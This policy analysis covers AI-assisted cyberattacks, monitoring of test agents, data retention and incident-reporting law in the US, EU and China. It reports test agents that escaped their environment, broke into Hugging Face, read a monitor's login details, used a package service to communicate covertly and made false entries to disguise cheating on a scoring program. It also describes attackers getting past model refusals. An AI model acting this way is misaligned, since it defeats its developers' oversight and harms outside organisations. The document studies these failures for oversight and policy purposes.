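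By October, Anthropic had somewhat widened access to its Mythos models. Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now includes recent Mythos models, so an individual researcher with Defense Access can use one on an ordinary paid plan, at extra cost. Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access and do not need new approval for current models. Anthropic now relies less on withholding Mythos models from most defenders and more on adjusting the safeguards for each group of users. Many more defenders can use the models as a result, but the company also depends more on the accuracy of its identity checks and classifiers.

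### Monitoring agents during tests

When a company tests its own agents, it doesn't have to identify a customer or uncover a hidden purpose. It wrote the task and can compare the agents' actions with it. But developers often switch off safeguards to measure the limits of a model's capabilities, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the US government's October guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop calls the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing test environments, though it is voluntary.

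For detection, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers monitor for unexpected activity and that they check and protect the monitors themselves. Both practices depend on preparations that the agencies recommend making before a test begins.

The most important preparation for monitoring is to define what the agent may do. The agencies advise developers to state the task and its limits clearly, give the agent only the access it needs, and restrict its network connections to a list of approved destinations where possible. Necessary traffic should pass through a monitored gateway that can record and stop each connection. An attempt to reach anything outside the list is then suspicious whatever the reason for it, so monitoring can avoid much of the uncertainty that makes customers hard to judge.

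NSA (2026) says developers should be ready for behaviour such as agents connecting to systems they are not supposed to use, moving sensitive data elsewhere, or exploiting vulnerabilities to gain access. The OpenAI agents did all three in July. The agencies also advise developers to look for ways an agent could copy its model's files or run a model where nobody is watching. An agent that did either could continue after the developer stopped the original test.

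Other recommendations address weaknesses that the July incident exposed. The agencies want agents to communicate only through intended channels, whereas the OpenAI agents used a package service as a message board. They also recommend single-use infrastructure, which the developer discards after a test. This would make it harder for agents to find keys that earlier agents had left behind. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. Isolated test environments therefore need monitoring too, since agents may find a way out.

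The monitors need protection for the same reason. OpenAI's agents had read the login details for one of them. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping the monitor's records and login details on systems the agents cannot reach. It can also stage a harmless breach of the rules to check that the alarm sounds and that a person responds. The agencies recommend similar drills, as well as tests of the controls by people and AI systems.

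Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers increasingly use other AI models to monitor them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that these monitors, often built from developers' own internal models, are now the main way companies oversee the agents working inside them. They want independent evaluators to work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as whether they cover every place where agents run, whether they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and whether they can be trusted. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The agencies' guidance also recommends working with outside auditors and evaluators.

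Independent tests are useful because a company may not know what its monitors miss. For example, OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have caught the Hugging Face agents sooner, but it based this estimate on applying the monitor to an incident it already understood. Evaluators would also need to test the monitor on behaviour its designers had not seen, and count how often it flagged normal work.

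Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers have tightened containment since the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this, because its staff saw warning signs for weeks but did not treat them as urgent.

Clear rules for responding to an alarm could have helped more than a more sensitive monitor. The agencies recommend that developers decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, automate the response where they can, and build ways to stop agents quickly. OpenAI's new rule follows this approach by requiring staff to pause an activity unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

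Such a strict rule would be unworkable for customers, because most alarms about them are false, but it is much more reasonable for tests. In a hypothetical test with 30,000 agents, of which 1,200 break the rules together, the filter from the earlier example would flag 1,140 of the rule-breakers and about 29 other agents, so over 97% of its flags would be correct. Most tests will have far fewer rule-breaking agents, so a larger share of their alarms will be false. But a needless pause wastes some hours of the developer's computing, while a needless ban can cut off a hospital's security team during an attack.

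## What monitoring cannot see and what it costs

Attackers can avoid a developer's monitoring by running a model outside the developer's systems, using another customer's account, or making the same requests a cybersecurity worker would. Developers and governments can close some of these gaps, but usually by collecting more information about customers or blocking more legitimate work.

### How attackers stay out of sight

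Monitoring fails most completely with open-weight models, because the developer has no accounts to ban and no records to investigate. According to Martin, the NCSC in November 2026 linked the rise in attacks to both cheap open models and illegally resold access. Without a breakdown of attacks between the two, it is hard to tell which gap in monitoring matters more.

Old models are often good enough for attackers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst there, said that the safeguards on older models are easy to overcome and that an attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session and try again. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model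 to find a way in, without saying how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike's account is consistent with that of the NCSC, which, unlike CrowdStrike, does not sell protection against such attacks.

When access is resold or stolen, the developer has the records but connects them to the wrong person. A reseller passes on requests from many buyers, and the developer sees only the reseller's accounts. A thief uses the account of a real business that may have passed every identity check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports thefts of business customers' login details and says they are difficult to detect without monitoring an account's traffic for unusual behaviour. Thieves also look for places where many keys are stored together. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, software that businesses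 use to connect to several AI services. Attackers exploited it within 36 hours and targeted databases of AI companies' keys.

An attacker can also divide the work among several models. In an attack on the dental practice, one company's model might write the scanning program, another's might adapt the exploit, and an open-weight model might sort the patient records. Each company would see only a small, fairly ordinary job. Egan and Nie point out that Anthropic's reports show policymakers only the threats on its own platform. Direct evidence that attackers do this is scarce, as one would expect if no company can see the whole attack.

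Even when one company sees everything, it may not be able to tell an attacker from a defender. An authorised tester and a criminal can run the same hacking framework and send a model nearly the same requests. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which the company cannot confirm from the requests alone.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many users rent, so cloud providers could check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks would help most at companies that run open-weight models for other people, because those companies receive the requests and could filter them as a developer does. A company that only rents out machines knows little more than the customer's name, payment details and use of computing power.

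Attackers could get round the checks with a stolen identity, a provider in a country without such rules, or their own hardware. Checking only big spenders would not work, since attacks with open-weight models are so cheap. The checks could still help by leaving investigators a payment trail and pushing some attackers towards weaker models that run on cheaper machines. This benefit is modest, and every honest customer would have to give up some privacy for it.

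AI companies could also share signals, such as payment details, network addresses and the names of organisations under attack. An attacker banned by one company would then find it harder to move to the next, and investigators might recognise an attack split across several services. But mistakes would spread too. If companies exchanged and acted on every flag from the earlier example of 10 million accounts, about 10,000 innocent customers could lose access to every major service at once. Companies could avoid most of this by sharing only cases that a human investigator had confirmed, leaving out the conversations, and making their own decisions about bans. However, this would delay warnings, and an attacker could switch services before the investigation ended.

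Companies also fear that sharing details of an attack will expose them to lawsuits or regulators. Egan and Nie want Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for the long term, because it protects US companies that share information about threats. When they wrote in February 2026, Congress had extended it only until September. Legal protection would not persuade the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models to share information, and Egan and Nie note that the US government cannot work with those companies as it does with American developers.

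Of these proposals, only detection at the victim's end can work whichever model the attacker uses. But Sophos says the data it collects from victims often contains no sign of AI. In one case it could show that attackers had used AI because they had left their development framework on a device it could examine. Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes it harder to connect attacks to a known group.

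Victims can still stop an attack without knowing that the attacker used AI. Today's noisy frameworks make this easier, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Better detection by victims would reduce the damage, but governments could not reliably learn from it how much AI had contributed.

### Storing customers' conversations

Developers store conversations to find misuse that spans many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. But the stored conversations may also contain medical records, legal advice and unreleased code from customers who have done nothing wrong.

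In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring this storage for its most capable models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reported that the company kept queries to Fable for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* added that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had negotiated, and that they could not opt out.

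Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms the retention requirement, which took effect on 9 June. The company keeps requests to Fable and Mythos, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. This applies even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Under a temporary arrangement, however, eligible businesses can now use Fable without retention for their own internal work. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

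Anthropic says that only a small group of approved reviewers can open stored conversations, and only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. It also says that a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and exempts approved business customers. It can withdraw the exemption for particular customers and models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its terms promise those customers advance written notice, which is fair to an innocent business but could warn an attacker to leave.

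Many businesses had chosen zero retention because of their own legal duties or promises to clients. Under Anthropic's June policy, they could either accept storage or keep using older models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed the policy less than three months later, after OpenAI announced a way to monitor its frontier models without keeping readable copies of customers' conversations. The headline overstates the change, since retention is still the default and only eligible customers can avoid it.

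OpenAI and Anthropic are now introducing similar systems. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems will look for patterns across related conversations, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or behind encryption keys OpenAI does not hold. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and the customer receives the full alert. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also sends alerts to the customer and does not require Anthropic staff to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must now provide the staff to handle those alerts.

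This arrangement works well if someone steals a bank's key, because the bank wants to find the thief. It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, who would receive a warning instead of an investigation. Limiting the option to businesses the developer has approved reduces that risk. Anthropic also says its real-time filters and enforcement still apply to customers with zero retention, but the filters are weakest against misuse that spans many requests.

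Stored conversations can also end up with governments. Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero retention, because it must report such material. A court or agency can demand only records that exist, so longer storage gives it more to ask for. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the authority has to go to the customer. A legal duty to keep logs would raise a harder problem, because the state would be ordering companies to create records that its own agencies might later want to read.

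### Defenders whose work is blocked

Filters also hinder people who are trying to prevent attacks. Anthropic designed Fable to pass security questions to a less capable model, and Mishcon de Reya found in its tests that security professionals triggered this during routine work that would not help an attacker. Neither the firm's account nor similar ones give a rate, so readers cannot tell whether the filters interrupt one legitimate task in ten or one in a thousand.

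The most prominent argument that safeguards can hinder defenders comes from Willison (2026). In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison calls the break-in the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software, because safeguards held back Hugging Face's investigators but not OpenAI's agents. Willison adds that Fable would not proofread the article and switched to a weaker model.

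Hugging Face's own disclosure supports part of this argument. It says the safeguards that blocked the company's analysis "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". This failure came while the company was trying to work out which login details the agents had touched.

But the refusals came after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, when it was analyzing the attack records. The disclosure does not show that they let the attack succeed or spread. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to them. Using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and it kept the attack records and exposed login details on its own machines. Willison therefore overstates the effect of the refusals when he describes a company unable to use OpenAI's models to "fend off" the attack.

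The case is also unusual as evidence about unequal access. The models OpenAI was testing refused less often and included one it had never released, so ordinary criminals could not use those versions (OpenAI, 2026). The incident shows that a developer's staff can remove restrictions that still apply to outside defenders, but it is weak evidence about whether criminals generally have better models than defenders do.

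Hugging Face, more cautious than some of its supporters, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own computers before an attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further, saying defenders cannot rely on tools that may refuse to help during an attack. Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. His point about reliability still stands, but few small organisations could follow the advice to run their own model. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run GLM-5.2 itself, but a dental practice would have to depend on a supplier.

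David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued after the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. This is persuasive for reading attack records, because GLM-5.2 completed that task, so blocking it on other models slowed a defender without hindering attackers. The argument is weaker for writing new exploits, because the best closed models are still several months ahead and a filter can delay attackers' access to their greater ability.

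Verified access could have prevented the problem, but OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the break-in. Approval needs to come before an emergency, because even a two-day review would have taken longer than the agents needed to gain administrator access.

Even with every filter removed, defenders would still be at a disadvantage. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker can use an agent that often fails or damages the target, but a hospital cannot let such an agent defend its network.

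### What a legal duty to monitor would have to specify

A law that required AI companies to monitor for misuse would have to say which companies it covered. If it covered only developers, it would miss cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers. It could not usefully cover everyone who downloads a model, because attackers would ignore the law. It would also need a way to decide which models are capable enough to justify monitoring. Anthropic makes that decision itself when it designates a model as "covered", but a legal duty would need a test that outsiders could apply.

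Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the duty extends to agents that a company runs internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Internal agents are easier to monitor because most of the records come from the company's own work and contain far less customer data.

How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends largely on what companies log. A record of times, targets and filter results can reveal an unusual account, but investigators usually need the conversations and the agent's commands to establish what happened. A law requiring companies to log full conversations would conflict with zero-retention agreements unless it allowed the logs to be stored under the customer's control. It would then need rules for cases where the customer is the suspect.

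Keeping conversations for 30 days is long enough to connect many related requests, but too short to help many victims, because an average breach reportedly lasts eight months. By then, the developer would have deleted the attacker's conversations unless something had already flagged them. Keeping every conversation for eight months would mean holding about eight times as much sensitive material at any moment. A more proportionate rule might let developers delete ordinary conversations after 30 days but require them to keep flagged ones and basic account records for longer. Investigators would still lose the conversations from attacks that no filter had flagged. Developers could keep records of their own test agents for a year or more with much less harm to privacy.

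An outside auditor would have to check that the monitoring works. Otherwise a company could comply by filling a database that nobody reads, or by raising alarms that nobody acts on, as happened at OpenAI before the July break-in. The auditor could test the filters with staged attacks and ordinary security work, then publish the share of attacks the filters miss and the share of legitimate requests they block. If regulators penalised only missed attacks, companies would have good reason to block more defenders. The auditor would need to see some real conversations, so the law should forbid passing them to the police or intelligence agencies without a court order.

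## What reporting the law requires now

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell any US authority that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Three states have passed laws that make AI developers report serious incidents, but most of the triggers in those laws require a death, an injury or enormous damage. The European Union has a broader rule, and OpenAI did notify the EU, although it is unclear whether it had to. Older data-breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation that was breached.

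### The three state laws

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law's reporting rules were unchanged as of May 2026, according to the legal database CounselStack. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Only California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

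The three laws share most of their definitions. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states. The final text of New York's law uses the same threshold as the other two, counting only disasters that harm more than 50 people. Some summaries still give older figures for New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the threshold as at least 100 people.

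The duty to report applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Unreleased models, such as those used for internal research, can count. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but only "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

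- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

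A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

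California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The different starting points could matter as much as the number of days. Under California's wording, a company might argue that it has not discovered an incident until it finishes investigating. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal before telling the Australian government, and later apologised for holding back its preliminary findings until its investigation was complete. New York's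 and Illinois's wording would rule out such a wait, but only for an incident serious enough for the law to cover.

Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a state could learn of an incident that the developer has missed or not disclosed. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

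The reports can be very short. On the states' forms, a developer fills in the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may send a corrected report but does not have to.

All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws but let officials share them with other parts of government. The public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will contain little if no incident meets the definition.

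California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

States may also learn of problems that do not qualify as critical safety incidents. Large developers must send a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. However, a developer that has not assessed a risk has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such rules can reward companies for assessing risks less carefully unless the law sets minimum requirements. Employees responsible for these risks can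 also go to the authorities, and the California and Illinois laws forbid companies to retaliate against them.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers only the law's section on safety plans and transparency, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering all of the developer's obligations under the law. The rules on incident reports are in a separate section, so an auditor would examine how a company plans to identify and respond to incidents, but the law does not clearly require a check on whether the company reported each one.

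### The Hugging Face break-in under state law

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, Arnold and Llerena compared the incident with the states' shared definition. They concluded that three of the four categories could not apply because they require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred.

The category for stolen or altered model weights does not cover the break-in because nobody was injured. The agents took code, keys and login details, but even the theft of a frontier model would not have qualified without an injury. The break-in also falls outside the category for catastrophic harm, since it came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

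The laws' loss-of-control category does not cover the incident either, because the loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. The category otherwise sounds much closer to what happened, since hundreds of agents spent days attacking systems that OpenAI had never told them to touch, and OpenAI did not know.

That leaves the deception category, which has several conditions that must all be met. One is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues later found false entries and attempts to disguise cheating, which make the case for deception stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote. But the agents targeted OpenAI's scoring program, and none of the three laws defines deception or settles whether fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company.

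The deception must also serve to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped their test environment by exploiting software flaws, which a lawyer could argue involved no deception. The false entries fit the condition better, if a scoring program counts as monitoring.

The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. The break-in took place during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure how well models write exploits, not whether they deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met.

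The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone cannot meet the condition.

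The laws require the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both, so one could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. But the alarming part was the hacking, while the false entries that investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. On this reading, OpenAI probably had no duty to report under state law. Fischer and Presta reach a similar conclusion about the wider series of incidents, writing that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

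A duty to report would not have produced much more information. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. It would have had until 4 August to report under California's deadline, or until 23 July under a 72-hour deadline. Its public statement was more detailed than the states' forms require. The forms have no question about earlier warnings, such as the agents that OpenAI's staff had seen breaking the rules in May and June.

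Every year, starting by January 2027, California must review the definitions that determine which models and developers are subject to its law, but it isn't required to review which incidents they must report. New York's law gives its new office the power to make rules and the task of recommending changes to the law.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property. A developer that breaks its obligations can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

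The EU's definition is broader than the American states'. It does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and an incident can qualify without injuring anyone.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet these obligations. According to a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, a company that signs the code agrees to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

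These reports must contain much more than the reports American states require. They include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. For the Hugging Face break-in, a proper root-cause analysis would probably have had to cover the earlier warnings and OpenAI's decision to resume testing. Companies must also keep the related records for at least five years.

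Signatories to the code agree to check news reports, research and public databases for incidents they cannot see themselves, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. This could help with misuse, because the victim or a security company may be the first to discover an attack.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU had not yet begun enforcing these rules when the break-in happened, so the investigation is an early test of them.

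It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. It did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and stolen login details may not amount to serious damage to property. However, the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, so a company could challenge them in court. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

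Whether the Act required a report affects what the AI Office can demand. If it did, an incomplete report could itself break the law. If it did not, OpenAI sent the Office more than it had to, and a harsh response could discourage other companies from doing the same.

The Office may still learn more about the break-in than any American regulator has. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they first agree on how to protect it. US officials could then learn about an American company from the Commission.

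### General rules on breaches and attacks

Several older rules apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business.

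This rule requires public disclosure, but it is designed for investors. A developer could reasonably conclude that 20 unwanted visa applications, or even a break-in at a much smaller company, would not affect its finances. The four-day period also starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, however long ago it happened.

All 50 states require organisations to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require them to notify regulators. Federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. If an attacker copied a dental practice's patient records, the practice would probably have to tell its patients. It would not usually know whether the attacker had used AI, and an AI company whose model the attacker used would not have suffered a breach itself.

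These laws also did not clearly require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Any duty to notify people whose data the agents had exposed would normally have fallen first on Hugging Face, which held the data. The laws do not cover incidents that expose no personal information, such as a false tip to the police.

Critical infrastructure will face a much broader rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, but the duties start only when CISA issues its final rule. Covered organisations will then have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA missed a legal deadline for the rule in October 2025 and two later targets. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule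 went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

The security company Kiteworks estimates that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). In 16 sectors, the 2024 draft covers organisations too large to count as small businesses, and some organisations of any size, such as certain hospitals. A small dental practice would probably be exempt. Organisations would have to keep evidence about reported incidents for two years.

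CISA could subpoena organisations that fail to report and refer them to the Justice Department, and federal contractors could lose government work. The law exempts submitted reports from public records requests and prevents regulators from using them as evidence in enforcement actions, though regulators could still investigate the incident by other means.

CIRCIA should give the government a much better count of attacks, but its count of those involving AI is likely to be less reliable. The reports will come from victims, and CISA's new reporting form uses the MITRE catalogue to describe attackers' behaviour. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that the catalogue has no way to record that an AI agent linked the stages of an attack.

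### Why most incidents fall outside these rules

The state AI laws leave out most misuse because they focus on what a model does on its own. A cyberattack counts towards a catastrophic risk only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, so the campaign would probably not have counted even if it had caused billions of dollars of damage.

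Expert-level help from a model also counts only when it is for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that gave a human hacker expert help with an attack on a power grid would not meet that part of the definition. The deception category does not cover such help either, because it applies to models that deceive their developer, not to customers who do. Anthropic had no obvious duty under these laws to publish its accounts of misuse.

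The EU's definition depends more on the damage than on who directed the attack. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the developer might have to report it. But the developer would first need to know about the shutdown and that its model was used. A company that releases an open-weight model will rarely know either.

Control incidents fall outside the reporting requirements for a different reason, which is that most have caused little damage. Neither the agent in Australia's Medicare portal nor the Claude model that submitted visa forms is known to have injured anyone. The false tip may have misled the Philadelphia police, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer. An outside laboratory was running the test in which Google's Gemini models entered three companies. The state laws would still have required Google to report the incident if it qualified, but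 nothing public suggests that it did.

None of the incident-reporting duties would apply to near misses. The regular summaries of internal risks that California requires might cover a near miss, but only if the developer had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

Laws against hacking punish intrusions but don't require anyone to report them, so they don't fill these gaps. They are also hard to apply to AI agents. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without instructions. Merken and Scarcella think prosecutors could still argue that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. That risk gives companies some reason to be careful about what they report voluntarily.

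### US federal policy

The federal government has asked AI companies to report incidents, but as of 30 November 2026 no federal law clearly required them to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. The government's main agreement with the industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed voluntarily in September. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and say the accord commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

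On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could help companies detect incidents, but neither deadline is for reporting incidents to the government.

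The White House task force's October demand for immediate disclosure went further. Developers have strong reasons to cooperate, because the White House can affect their business in many other ways. But the demand does not have the force of a statute, and a company that ignored it would not face a fine like those in the state laws.

In the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, which include notifying the government. The practices cover control incidents, which do not have to harm anyone, so most of the incidents they cover fall outside the binding state laws. The Hugging Face break-in clearly counts as a control incident, and so does the Medicare case if the agent broke its limits as the Australian government describes.

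The agencies also recommend that developers rehearse reporting in their drills and set up a channel through which outsiders can tell them about incidents. Governments need such channels too. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare breach to a general public email address, according to Fischer and Presta, which was a poor way to warn a government about an intrusion. NIST plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to do more work on sharing information about AI incidents.

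Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company misleads people about it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The three state laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. These rules make it riskier for a company to publish a false account of an incident, but they do not generally require companies to report incidents publicly.

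Congress is considering stronger rules. One bill, which Merken and Scarcella reported on in September, would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", and unlike the state laws, it is meant to apply before anyone suffers concrete harm. A Senate proposal would instead give companies a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary ask for evidence that they were taking precautions. Those requests could reveal weak safeguards, but they would not require companies to report each incident.

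All three state laws provide a way for developers to follow a federal reporting standard instead, if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own reporting rules. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits. These conditions would not stop Congress from overriding the state laws. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

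### China's reporting duties

China's rules cover some misuse that the American laws leave out, but they were mainly written to control content. Under measures adopted in 2023, companies that offer generative AI services must remove unlawful content, correct their models where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require companies to keep records and make a "timely" report to the national internet regulator and other departments. The Future of Life Institute, which summarised these duties in 2025, notes that they do not directly address catastrophic risks from frontier models.

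China also has a general framework for emergencies, whose four phases include prevention and monitoring. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) recommended that Chinese regulators use it as a basis for requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety policies. China's duty to report misuse could matter a great deal for services that Chinese companies host themselves, but it matters much less for their open-weight models.

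### The rules compared

The table shows the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
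| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
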